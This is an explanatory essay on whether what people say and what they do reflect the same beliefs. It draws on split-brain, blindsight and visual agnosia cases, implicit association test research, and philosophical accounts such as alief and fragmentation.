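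Reports of ordinary beliefs should do well on all four counts. When someone asks the woman by the window whether she thinks it will rain, the question is specific and about the present, she can think about the weather as she answers, and no false answer is more tempting than the true one. None of these experiments tested a report of that kind. An experimenter could ask people whether they think there is a mug on the desk in front of them and then watch where they reach, but would expect too few mistakes to have much reason to run the study.

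## What happens when brain damage separates speech from action?

After some brain injuries, people make mistakes about things as plain as a mug on a desk. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain in a woman known as T.J. When testers blindfolded her and put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. Yet when they touched the fingers of that hand, her left thumb pointed to the correct places. Other patients have damage to the brain's visual areas, and their hands respond accurately to things they say they can't see or can't describe. If speech and action can have separate causes, as they would if Stich's two stores existed, these patients should provide the clearest examples.

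### The chicken and the shovel

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that connects the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. The left hemisphere receives what a person sees to the right of the point she is looking at, and it controls her right hand. The right hemisphere receives what is on the left and controls the left hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech.

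To show a picture to one hemisphere, an experimenter asks the patient to stare at a dot in the middle of a screen and flashes the picture to one side. The flash lasts about a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move there. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum passes the information to the other hemisphere. In the classic experiments, patients who had lost that connection said they had seen nothing when an object appeared on the left, but they picked out the correct object with their left hand.

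In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux flashed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a teenage patient, P.S., and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to choose matching pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

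His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, but he could see that he had pointed to a shovel. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that uses the information it has to explain whatever the person does or feels. T.J. may have given another example when her right hand couldn't arrange coloured cubes to match a pattern. After struggling for a while, she said there was something wrong with her vision, but she then completed five of six patterns with her left hand.

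P.S. gave a false causal report about the shovel. He presumably believed that shovels are useful for cleaning chicken sheds, so the experiment does not show that he misreported his beliefs about shovels. Another test came closer to producing a false content report. A patient whose right hemisphere had received the instruction "walk" stood up and said he was going to get a Coke. Like the hypnotised man with the umbrella, he may have credited himself with a thought he never had.

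The left hand's choice of a shovel still needs explaining. A snowy scene doesn't look like a shovel, so the right hemisphere must have recognised the snow and used the information that people clear snow with shovels. It is hard to see how it could do that without states that have content.

In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) questioned P.S.'s right hemisphere more directly. It couldn't speak, but it could understand language, and P.S. could spell out its answers with Scrabble letters. The experimenter asked each question aloud, replacing the key words with "blank", and flashed the missing words to the right hemisphere. P.S. could not say what those words were, which suggests that his left hemisphere wasn't producing the answers. He spelled "Paul" when asked who he was, and "Liz" when asked for his favourite girl. When asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile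 race", although he usually said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman.

He also pointed to numbers to rate how good or bad words were. The first time, the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. About a month later, with different words and a five-point scale, the two hemispheres' ratings matched for 12 of 16 words and differed by more than one point for only one.

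The conflicting answers about jobs are weak evidence of separate ambitions, since a teenage boy can want to race cars and also expect to become a draftsman. But if LeDoux and colleagues are right about where the answers came from, each hemisphere had states that guided a hand and could also produce words. That looks more like two sets of beliefs in one head than like a person with no beliefs. An interviewer who only listened to P.S. speak would have learned about only one set.

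LeDoux and colleagues warned against taking P.S. as typical, because no other split-brain patient they knew of had so much language in the right hemisphere. In other patients, the right hemisphere cannot spell out answers. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues point out in *Unifying control over the body* (2018) that these patients can still match a picture on the left with a spoken word or a related object, and remember the picture to compare it with a later one. The patient can't put the states behind these choices into words, but those states combine with much other information, as Stich thought beliefs do.

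### Patients who could answer either way

The classic description implies that a patient's answer should depend on how he gives it. In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues tested this with two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. According to *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017), earlier researchers had described the effect without measuring how large it was. In the five new experiments, as *The Psychologist* describes them, the patients had to locate or identify pictures and shapes on one side of a screen, or compare those on the two sides.

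The split-brain patients could not compare things shown on opposite sides of the visual field, so their perception was divided. But they could report that something was there, and say where and what it was with accuracy well above chance, anywhere in the visual field. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even when they were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that each patient was still one conscious perceiver, whose visual information was not integrated.

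Volz and colleagues think the patients could have given the same answers with two separate streams of consciousness. They suggest three ways this might work:

- **Cues.** A slight movement of the eyes or face, started by one hemisphere, can tell the other where something was. With a small set of possible answers, it can even help to convey what it was.
- **Control of both hands.** Either hemisphere may be able to direct either hand in simple tasks such as pointing.
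- **Deeper connections.** The surgery leaves pathways lower in the brain that can carry rough information about location.

There is some striking evidence that one hemisphere can cue the other. A split-brain patient called L.B. could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". The hemispheres can also look more united than they are because one hemisphere can control both hands. When the patient J.W. saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a dog on top of a fire, but never a hot dog.

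Pinto and colleagues objected that their patients pointed just as quickly when the information had to cross between hemispheres. Volz and colleagues reply that people who had the surgery many years ago could have become very fast at cueing themselves, and that Pinto and colleagues did not report reaction times for the spoken answers. Self-cueing is possible, but it would explain almost any result unless somebody detects the cues. Volz and colleagues suggest recording patients' eye and muscle movements throughout the task.

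de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review whose authors include both Pinto and Volz, concludes that the evidence cannot yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two. It also raises a problem for the classic reports. Every patient tested so far has been able to detect and locate things on both sides, so those who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't tell what it was. The patient's words would then have been less mistaken than the experimenters supposed.

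L.B.'s spoken answers were good evidence of what his right hemisphere had received, even if he had to count to reach them. This is true however many conscious perceivers there are.

### One centimetre of fibres

A newer group of patients also shows the classic separation. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, B.T., who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, the researchers touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another, the patient had to name an object by touch.

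| Patient | Fibres left | Touches located on the same hand | Touches located on the other hand | Objects named from the right hand | Objects named from the left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| N.R. | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| L.J. | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

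T.J.'s results are convincing evidence of a disconnection. She could feel touches on her left hand, since she located them with the thumb of that hand, but the information reached neither her speech nor, in most trials, her right hand. N.R.'s results are less convincing, because Bekir and colleagues counted patients as disconnected when they did not do significantly better than chance, and naming three of five objects falls just short of that. They also set chance at 20%, which is high for someone naming an object.

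Bekir and colleagues suggest that cues may explain what Pinto and colleagues found. But they tested their three completely split patients 6 to 34 months after surgery, much sooner than Pinto and colleagues tested theirs, so the two groups may differ in how far they had recovered. A later study with Pinto, *Visual integration across fixation*, makes these results harder to interpret. It describes a patient who could still combine information from the two sides deliberately, but not automatically, and who was unaware that the automatic process had failed.

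Of these patients, B.T. tells us the most about intact brains. According to UC Santa Barbara, his surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. The remaining fibres are at the back, which researchers associate mainly with vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to have trouble passing information about touch between his hemispheres. He had no trouble with any of the tasks. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also reports that activity in his two hemispheres was still widely coordinated.

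B.T. had nearly six years to recover before the researchers first tested him, while some earlier patients with a similar remnant showed partial separation within six months of surgery. His brain may therefore have had to reorganise before so few fibres could prevent separation. Still, if a centimetre of the corpus callosum can be enough, a person with all of it is unlikely to have separate beliefs in each hemisphere, one set for speech and one for action.

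### Lights that a patient says he can't see

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is the first part of the cortex to receive most information from the eyes. People who lose part of it become blind in the matching part of their visual field. Some can still locate or distinguish things there if an experimenter tells them to guess. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with first demonstrating this ability, which Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues called blindsight.

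Their best-known patient was D.B. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how they first asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed. His eye movements matched its position only weakly, but when he reached for the place with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also guess well above chance whether a shape was an X or an O. He was astonished to hear how well he had done, because he thought he had only been guessing.

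In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey compared success and confidence more clearly by having another patient, G.Y., bet money on his guesses about patterns in his blind area. He was right about 70% of the time, when chance was 50%, but placed the higher bet on only about half of his correct guesses. He would have earned the most by always betting high.

Some researchers think such patients do see something, but so faintly that they prefer to say they don't. Signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say so, shows how this could happen. It measures sensitivity by

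d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is how often someone says "yes" when there is a light, the false-alarm rate is how often he says "yes" when there isn't, and z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one man says "yes" to 69% of lights and on 31% of trials without a light. A more cautious man says "yes" to 16% and 2%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they detect lights equally well, although the second denies seeing most of them.

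Suppose the cautious man has to say which of two flashes of the screen contained the light. He no longer has to decide whether his impression is strong enough to count as seeing. With a d′ of 1, he should choose correctly about 76% of the time. An experimenter who compared his denials with his guesses might mistake his caution for blindsight.

There is evidence that some patients with apparent blindsight have faint conscious vision, which they have no good way to report if they must choose between "seen" and "guessed". According to *The nature of blindsight*, some patients do better when the instructions ask whether they were "aware" of a signal than when they ask whether they "saw" it. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called G.R., but a third experiment suggested that her vision was severely degraded and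 still conscious. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found that whether their patient S.L. seemed to see unconsciously depended on how they asked her to describe her experience.

Caution doesn't explain every case. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys moved their eyes to show either where a target was or whether there was one. In the affected half of the visual field, they were more sensitive when choosing a location than when detecting the target. The sensitivity measure accounts for willingness to say "yes", so caution alone cannot produce this difference. The difference did not appear for faint targets in the normal half. Azzopardi and Cowey had found a similar gap in G.Y. in 1997.

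The monkeys gave both kinds of answer with their eyes, so they had not specifically lost a connection to speech. The same is true of people with blindsight, who can make their guesses aloud. An observer who hears G.Y. say "I can't see anything" learns very little about what will guide his next guess, and would learn a good deal more from the guess itself, whether spoken or pointed. Blindsight therefore separates what patients acknowledge from what they can use, which is a different division from Stich's.

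### Posting a card

Carbon monoxide poisoning left a woman called D.F. with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise shapes by sight. She could still see, but she could not tell a square from a rectangle by looking at them.

In the best-known test, experimenters turned an upright disc with a large slot in it to different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that D.F.'s descriptions of the slot's angle had little or no relation to the actual angle. Yet she had no difficulty reaching out from an arm's length away to "post" her hand or a card into the slot, and her hand began to turn in the right direction as soon as she started to reach. *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* calls her posting flawless.

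D.F. also failed when she had to hold a card still at the same angle as the slot. She could use the angle when reaching for the slot, but she couldn't say what it was or copy it. Copying the angle is nonverbal, so the division wasn't between speech and action in general.

Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, attribute this to two visual pathways in the brain. The ventral stream, which was damaged in D.F., produces what people consciously see. The dorsal stream controls actions such as grasping. People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal stream, have the reverse problem. They can describe an object well but struggle to reach for it correctly.

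Other researchers doubt that D.F.'s dorsal stream was intact. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, note that she had a small injury there and that she reached and grasped badly when the target was off to one side. More than 45 published studies concern her, according to *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, so a mistake about her would affect a large part of the evidence.

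Thomas Schenk also suspected that touch was helping D.F. In most grasping experiments, she felt the object at the end of each attempt, but she got no such feedback when estimating its size. In 2012 he reported that she stopped adjusting her grip to an object's size when there was nothing to touch. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* suggests instead that without touch, people start to grasp as if they were only pretending to. D.F. may have failed because pretending requires her to perceive the object's shape. Schenk's objection is in any case weaker for the slot, since her hand was already turning before it touched anything.

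### Is guiding a hand a kind of believing?

Something in D.F.'s brain represented the angle of the slot. This representation could be wrong, in which case the card would hit the edge, and its effect on her movements depended on whether she meant to post the card or hold it still. Explaining her success therefore requires a state with content, at least in the sense that a theory of vision uses the word.

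But the state doesn't do much of what beliefs do. If D.F. had believed that the slot was upright, she could have used that belief to copy the angle or work out which of two slots was upright. Similarly, *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* reports that she could grasp objects of any shape but did not reliably pick up tools by the part needed to use them, such as the handle of a hammer. The information that shaped her grip did not combine with what she knew about hammers. The state resembles those that let people see depth in Julesz's dot patterns, which Stich classed as subdoxastic because people can neither report them nor reason from them.

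D.F. believed that there was a slot in front of her and that the experimenter wanted her to post the card. She could report these beliefs, and without them she would have had no reason to lift her arm. D.B. likewise reached for a light because Weiskrantz had asked him to. In both cases, beliefs the patients could report led to the action, and visual information they could not report helped determine its direction.

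A blindsight patient who acted on such information without being asked would be a stronger case for unreported beliefs. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that even thirsty patients don't spontaneously reach for a glass of water in their blind area, which suggests that the information doesn't combine with their desires as a belief would. However, *Unconscious knowledge* describes patients who walk around obstacles without being told to guess. Avoiding a chair still requires less than believing that it is there, because a patient who believed that could also decide to sit on it.

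The philosopher Ned Block imagined a person with blindsight who learns to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field. The thought that there is an X on his left just comes to him, and he has learned that such thoughts are usually right. He would still say that he sees nothing there, but he would believe that there is an X, would say so, and could act on it for any purpose. Once the information functioned as a belief, he could report it again. People with actual blindsight don't form such beliefs or use the information this freely.

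The split-brain cases are different because the right hemisphere does more than adjust a movement. P.S. chose the shovel with his left hand because of what the scene showed, and his right hemisphere apparently had preferences and plans. That is much closer to belief, whether or not he could have reported it.

### From damaged brains to intact ones

Evidence from split-brain patients supports Stich's claim that the same-state assumption could turn out to be false. It doesn't show that the assumption is false of people with intact brains, because cutting the corpus callosum may create the separation that experimenters then find.

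Researchers have looked for a similar division between perception and action in healthy people. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues used an illusion in which a disc looks larger when small circles surround it. The illusion affected people's judgments of the disc's size more than how wide they opened their fingers to pick it up. Volker Franz and others later found that this difference largely disappeared when the two tasks were more closely matched. *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception*, as its title indicates, also favours a shared source for both. Experimenters have also produced what looks like blindsight in healthy people by magnetically disrupting their visual cortex, but *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes that people's caution in reporting what they saw might explain those results too.

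Even if healthy people do have two visual systems, the separation between speech and action would be modest. The woman who takes her umbrella can't report some of the information that guides her hand whenever she picks something up, such as how far her fingers open or when her wrist begins to turn. But she can say that the umbrella is by the door and that she expects rain, and nothing in D.F.'s case or G.Y.'s suggests that these beliefs have no effect on where she reaches.

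## What does a person believe when words and actions conflict?

People with undamaged brains also say one thing and do another. A woman crossing a glass bridge at the Grand Canyon sincerely tells her sister that it is perfectly safe, but trembles all the way across. Philosophers have given at least six accounts of what she believes. Jenson argues that conflicts between words and behaviour are so widespread that cognitive science should stop using the notion of belief.

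### Fragile things

Belief is fragile, in Jenson's sense, if independent measures of it disagree widely and nobody can adequately explain the differences away. Another of his examples is phlogiston, which chemists expected to escape from burning objects and make them lighter. Wood did become lighter when it burned, but metals became heavier.

His argument about belief, which he published in 2015, has four steps:

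1. What people say and what they do are both reliable ways, other things being equal, to find out what they believe.
2. Experiments regularly find that the two give contradictory results.
3. None of the usual explanations removes the contradictions.
4. Belief is therefore fragile, and cognitive science should drop it.

This conclusion is milder than Stich's in 1983. The debate about whether beliefs are real has revived in recent years, but hardly anyone now defends the radical eliminativism of the 1980s, as Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski observe in *Unreal Beliefs*. Jenson would let people go on talking about beliefs, just as people outside botany can go on talking about trees even though botanists have no category that contains all trees and nothing else. Botanists classify plants by whether they flower, and only some trees do.

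Jenson suggests replacing belief with at least two kinds of state, "automatic" and "control" representations. He imagines Sarah, a professor who has campaigned for civil rights but, as an admissions officer, rejects a disproportionate number of applicants with names more typical of African Americans. A control representation of the races as intellectually equal would explain what she writes. An automatic representation of them as unequal would explain her decisions, especially when she is tired. The proposal yields the prediction that her bias should be worse late in the day. But Jenson admits that it is only a sketch, whereas chemists who gave up phlogiston had oxygen to replace it.

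Moore objects that fragility is not simply the reverse of robustness. Agreement between independent methods is strong evidence, but when they disagree, one of them may be inaccurate. If a bathroom scale and a doctor's scale give different weights, nobody concludes that the patient has no weight. Moore also points out that beliefs only typically lead to assertions and actions, so a state that lacks one of these effects could still be a belief, though an untypical one. Both objections make Jenson's argument depend on its third step, where he has to show that the measures are good and that they really disagree about the same thing.

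### Fudge, lemonade and a sweater

Jenson's first example is the stocking study, but the shoppers' words and choices in that study agreed. His second is the psychologist Paul Rozin's research on contamination. People were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, drink lemonade from a sterilised bedpan, or throw darts at a picture of someone they loved. In a study by Carol Nemeroff and Rozin, people refused to wear a sweater that had supposedly belonged to Adolf Hitler, even after hearing that it had been thoroughly washed. Jenson thinks they behaved as if they believed that the fudge was faeces and that evil could pass through a sweater, although they would deny believing either.

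The sweater study provides little evidence of what participants would say they believe. Jenson introduces it by saying only that some would probably deny the belief if asked, but in his conclusion he describes them as having denied it.

The behaviour is also hard to interpret. A woman may find the fudge disgusting because it looks like faeces, without believing that it is faeces. If she thought the lemonade was urine, she would probably complain to the experimenter and warn the next participant. She might refuse the sweater because wearing it would feel like an insult to Hitler's victims, and she could give that as her reason.

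Moore offers a better example. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner showed young children a puppet that left some cheese in one place and went away. The cheese was moved to a second place while the puppet couldn't see. When the puppet came back, the experimenters asked where it would look for the cheese. Among children older than two years and eleven months, 90% looked toward the first place, the correct answer, but only 45% gave that answer in words. The gaze and the answer were responses to the same question, and disgust can't explain the difference. But children start to answer such questions correctly at about four, so this conflict may occur only while they are learning what beliefs are. The study doesn't show that adults' words and expectations conflict in the same way.

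### Sorting faces and words

Jenson relies most on the implicit association test, or IAT, which psychologists designed to measure attitudes that people can't or won't report. In the version about race, participants first say anonymously whether they prefer European Americans, prefer African Americans or like both equally. Then they do a sorting task:

1. Faces and words appear on a screen, and the participant sorts each one as quickly as she can by pressing one of two keys. European American faces share a key with good words, such as "joy". African American faces share the other key with bad words, such as "evil".
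2. The pairings change, so that African American faces now share a key with good words and European American faces with bad ones.
3. The researchers compare her speed under the two arrangements.

The usual score is

score = (average time in step 2 − average time in step 1) ÷ standard deviation of her times

Suppose a woman takes 700 milliseconds on average in the first step and 850 in the second, and her times have a standard deviation of 300. Her score is 0.5, which researchers would read as an automatic preference for European Americans. The order of the two pairings varies between participants, because learning one arrangement can slow a person down on the next.

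Most participants are slower in the second step, although most say they like both groups equally. Jenson cites a 2007 review in which people's average preference for White over Black people was 0.80 standard deviations on the test and 0.31 in their self-reports. He calls the disagreement over race "the widest possible variance across measures".

The average Implicit Association Test (IAT) score and the average self-report both show a preference for White people, which narrows the conflict between them. Averages also can't show whether the measures disagree about individuals. If the IAT overstated everyone's self-reported preference by the same amount, it would contradict many people's claims to have no preference but still rank people exactly as their own reports do. The test's zero point is also open to question, because someone could be slightly slower with one pairing for reasons unrelated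 to preference.

### How far do the two measures disagree?

To find out whether people with higher scores on the implicit association test also report stronger preferences, researchers calculate the correlation between the scores and the reports. *A Meta-Analysis on the Correlation Between the Implicit Association Test …* (2005) combined 126 studies of many topics and found an average correlation of .24, which is low for two supposed measures of the same thing.

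That meta-analysis lists five possible reasons for a low correlation between the IAT and the questionnaire. People may shade their answers, lack introspective access to what the IAT measures, or recall different information on the two occasions. The methods may also differ in ways that lower the correlation, or the two may measure entirely unrelated things. Lack of access and unrelated states would both fit Jenson's proposal that there is more than one kind of state. But if the IAT and the questionnaire measure unrelated states, they are not conflicting measures of belief, and a difference between their results would not be a problem.

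Random error lowers the correlation too. In a 2020 review, Anthony Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between two sittings of the same IAT at about .50, so a person's score today only moderately predicts her score next month. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the highest one that the reliabilities of the two measures allow. Suppose the observed correlation is .25 and the reliabilities are .5 for the IAT and .8 for the questionnaire. The corrected correlation is .25 ÷ √(.5 × .8), or about .40. The correction is too large if some people's attitudes really changed between sittings, because it treats those changes as error. It also doesn't make any particular person's score more reliable.

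The size of the correction depends on what counts as error. Replication Index, a blog by a critic of the test, claims that IAT scores and self-reports about race correlate highly once random and systematic error are removed. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), the blog adds that a model with a single attitude often fits the data as well as one with separate implicit and explicit attitudes. Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 from the answers of about 24,000 people. Results from different reaction-time tests may agree because the tests detect the same hidden attitude or because they all favour people who sort quickly and switch easily. An analyst who removes this agreement as error may also remove the implicit attitude.

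### Which measure predicts behaviour?

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) reviewed 184 samples and found that self-reports correlated more strongly on average with behaviour, judgments and bodily reactions (.36) than the IAT, a reaction-time test, did (.27). If speech had little connection with the states that guide behaviour, the IAT should have been the better predictor. Self-reports were less predictive on socially sensitive topics, where people may want to make a good impression.

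A later meta-analysis by Kurdi, Seitchik and others (2018) covered behaviour toward other social groups. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) and self-reports each predicted a small part of this behaviour that the other did not, and the IAT's part was slightly larger. The results varied enormously with study design, and Kurdi and Seitchik complain that researchers regularly ignored measurement error.

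The best recent evidence comes from a study designed jointly by psychologists who disagreed about indirect measures of racial attitudes. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), Axt, Connor and colleagues gave 2,114 White Americans questionnaires, indirect measures and laboratory tasks that can reveal discrimination, and analysed the results with models that allow for measurement error. Self-reports explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and the indirect measures explained only about another 2.5%. Participants may guess what a laboratory task is about and act as they have just described themselves, so the figure for self-reports might be lower outside the laboratory. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that what people say about race has little to do with how they act.

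Jenson treats speech as one way of detecting beliefs, and reaction times and other behaviour as another. In the 2026 study, speech agreed with behaviour better than reaction times did. Replication Index reports that other indirect measures agree poorly with the IAT, including one that tests whether seeing a face speeds up a person's response to good or bad words. If disagreement between measures is a reason to drop belief, it is at least as good a reason to drop the automatic representations Jenson would put in its place.

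### Liking, associating and believing

The IAT and the questionnaire also measure different things. The questionnaire records whom a person says she likes. The IAT measures how easily she sorts certain faces with certain words, and she might be quicker with one pairing because of films and news reports whose message she rejects. Neither measures whether she believes that the races are equal.

Jenson replies that preferences are evidence of beliefs, and that people would naturally take "I like both groups equally" to imply a belief in equality. But a father can love his two daughters equally and think one is cleverer. Someone who infers a belief from a preference has to guess how the two are connected, and the guess could be wrong for the questionnaire, the IAT or both.

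He also notes that the IAT and self-reports can diverge over brands such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, where few people have much reason to deceive themselves. That divergence counts against embarrassment as a general explanation, but it doesn't show that a woman who says she prefers Pepsi and is quicker to sort Coca-Cola with good words has contradictory beliefs about either drink.

A fairer test would ask a person the same question in two ways, as the puppet experiment did with small children. For example, an experimenter could ask an employer which of two applicants would do a job better, then see which one the employer trusts with an urgent task.

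### The visitor on the glass bridge

Tamar Gendler describes a visitor who trembles as she crosses a glass walkway. The visitor knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says that she is in no danger, but she sweats and wants to get across as soon as possible. This case avoids the problems of measurement, because everyone can see her tremble and hear what she says. Marley-Payne uses it in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* to compare views of belief. The table gives six answers to the question of what she believes.

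| Answer | Does she believe that the bridge is safe? | What her statement tells a listener |
|---|---|---|
| Belief goes with speech and judgement | Yes | What she believes, but not how her body will react |
| Belief goes with action | Yes, but she may also believe that it is dangerous | One of her beliefs, which may not be the one guiding her at the moment |
| Belief and "alief" | Yes, but she has a habitual response to danger | What she believes and will probably choose if she thinks about it |
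| No determinate answer | In some respects | Part of a pattern that the listener has to fill in by watching her |
| Two kinds of belief | Yes on reflection, no otherwise | What she will do when she stops to think |
| Separate stores of belief | In one store yes, in another no | What she will do in situations like the one in which she spoke |

On the first answer, which Marley-Payne calls intellectualism, people believe what they sincerely say and consciously judge. The best reason for this view is that these judgments respond to evidence. A woman who trembles on a bridge she says is safe would stop calling it safe if a guard shouted that a panel had cracked, but no engineer's report would stop her trembling.

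Marley-Payne replies that neither the visitor's judgements nor her bodily reactions respond perfectly to evidence. He imagines a meat-eater who ignores everything he hears about cruelty to animals and changes his mind only when he visits a slaughterhouse. The visitor on the glass, meanwhile, might stop trembling if she jumped up and down and saw that it held. People also can't always combine the things they can report. Many can't think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", though they can easily spell "deny". These examples show that the difference between judgements and bodily reactions is one of degree, though in her case it is considerable.

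Intellectualism has another advantage here. The visitor chose to walk onto the bridge, which she is unlikely to have done if she thought it would break. Her most important action is consistent with her words, and only her trembling and hurry conflict with them.

### A name for the trembling

Gendler accepts that the visitor believes the bridge is safe and proposes a second kind of state, called alief, to explain why she trembles. An alief is an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a certain way to how things appear. The sight of the drop beneath her feet triggers the same response as an open ledge would. This explains why reassurance doesn't help, without attributing contradictory beliefs to her.

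Jenson thinks the contrast between belief and alief is too sharp, because beliefs can be stubborn and aliefs can change. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some of them, at random, that they had got 24 of 25 right and others that they had got only 10 right, then later admitted making up the scores. People who had heard the high score still thought they were better than others at the task. Training, meanwhile, can weaken aliefs such as automatic stereotypes.

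He adds that if aliefs determine what people do whenever they conflict with beliefs, then beliefs no longer guide action in the way everyday explanations assume. That may be true of some of Sarah's decisions, but the visitor walked onto the bridge because of what she believed.

We also may not need a new word. Thompson (2016) argues in *Believe It or Not* that a conflict between what someone professes and what she implicitly believes isn't mysterious enough by itself to require a new kind of state. An even more familiar word, "fear", describes the trembling. People are often afraid of things they know are harmless, such as house spiders. If the visitor said "I'm not afraid", that report would be false, but her statement that the bridge is safe would still express what she believes.

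### Letting actions count

Marley-Payne would also call the state behind someone's behaviour a belief if it is sophisticated enough. In his best example, from the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer kept Rafael Nadal on one side of the court by hitting several backhands there, then attacked the other side. Federer was using what he knew about Nadal, the court and his own shots, but he had no time to deliberate. Marley-Payne argues that we attribute beliefs largely to predict and influence what people do, and that a state like Federer's serves this purpose as well as one he could put into words.

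Marley-Payne counts the states behind speech as beliefs, as well as those behind action, so someone who speaks one way and acts another can have contradictory beliefs. His solution is that people believe things relative to a task. The visitor might believe, for the purpose of advising her sister, that the bridge is safe and, for the purpose of crossing it, that it is dangerous.

The danger is that any reflex could then count as a belief about some very narrow task. A reader of Marley-Payne's article raised the case of a state that only makes a person flinch at bright lights. Marley-Payne answers that a belief must also respond to evidence and combine with other states to guide a range of behaviour. The visitor's trembling may not meet that standard, because it makes her hurry but probably wouldn't lead her to keep her sister off the bridge or ask the staff to close it.

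### Cases without a yes or no

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) treats a belief as a pattern of tendencies, so he sees no need to find a single state that is the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest and to be surprised if the fridge is empty. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and a person who fits about half of the pattern is somewhere between believing and not believing. The merit of this view is that it doesn't force us to decide whether a person has the belief when we already know everything she says, feels and does.

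Jenson objects that saying Sarah "sort of believes" in equality doesn't explain why she turns applicants down or how she might change. That is true, but describing when she turns them down would be a good start on answering both questions, and Schwitzgebel's account still allows psychologists to look for causes.

Schwitzgebel's account also suggests a difference between the visitor and Sarah. He excuses departures from the pattern when they occur only in narrow circumstances and don't matter much. For example, a man who hides his beer from a guest still believes he has some. The visitor trembles only when she can see the drop, so it seems fair to excuse her and say she believes the bridge is safe. Sarah's decisions affect other people's lives, and if she also showed bias in marking essays and choosing assistants, it would be misleading to say simply that she believes in equality.

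Keith Frankish, in a comment on Marley-Payne, prefers to distinguish two kinds of belief. A reflective belief guides a person by coming to mind as a conscious thought, while a non-reflective belief guides her without coming to mind. Either kind can affect both speech and action. Someone like Sarah might campaign for anonymous marking because she remembers her views on equality, and then remark without thinking that a particular Black student isn't very bright. This distinction improves on dividing beliefs by whether they produce speech or action, and is quite different from Stich's two stores.

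The distinction is also useful in practice. Argument is more likely to change a reflective belief, while experience is more likely to change a non-reflective one. An employer who wants Sarah to act on her egalitarian belief could ask her to write down her reasons before each decision. Marley-Payne doubts that two kinds of belief are enough, since people's snap judgements, considered judgements and mental images can all conflict. He also thinks that deliberate and automatic thinking depend on each other too closely to involve separate sets of beliefs.

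The last answer keeps a single kind of belief but puts a person's beliefs in separate compartments. Thompson attributes this view, known as fragmentation, to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and Andy Egan. Lewis gave an example from his life in Princeton, where he used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, but he used different ones on different occasions and never had them all in mind at once.

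Fragmentation best explains lapses. Marley-Payne describes Ben, who hears that roadworks have closed the bridge on his way to work. He tells people that he will have to go round, but the next morning he sets off toward the bridge. His routine brings up the old information, while a question brings up the new. The theory fits the visitor less well, because she can tremble while saying that her bridge is safe. It can also be made to fit almost any behaviour unless its defenders say in advance which situations will bring up which beliefs. If they can, a listener will know when to trust what Ben says, and might sensibly ask about his route as he gets into the car.

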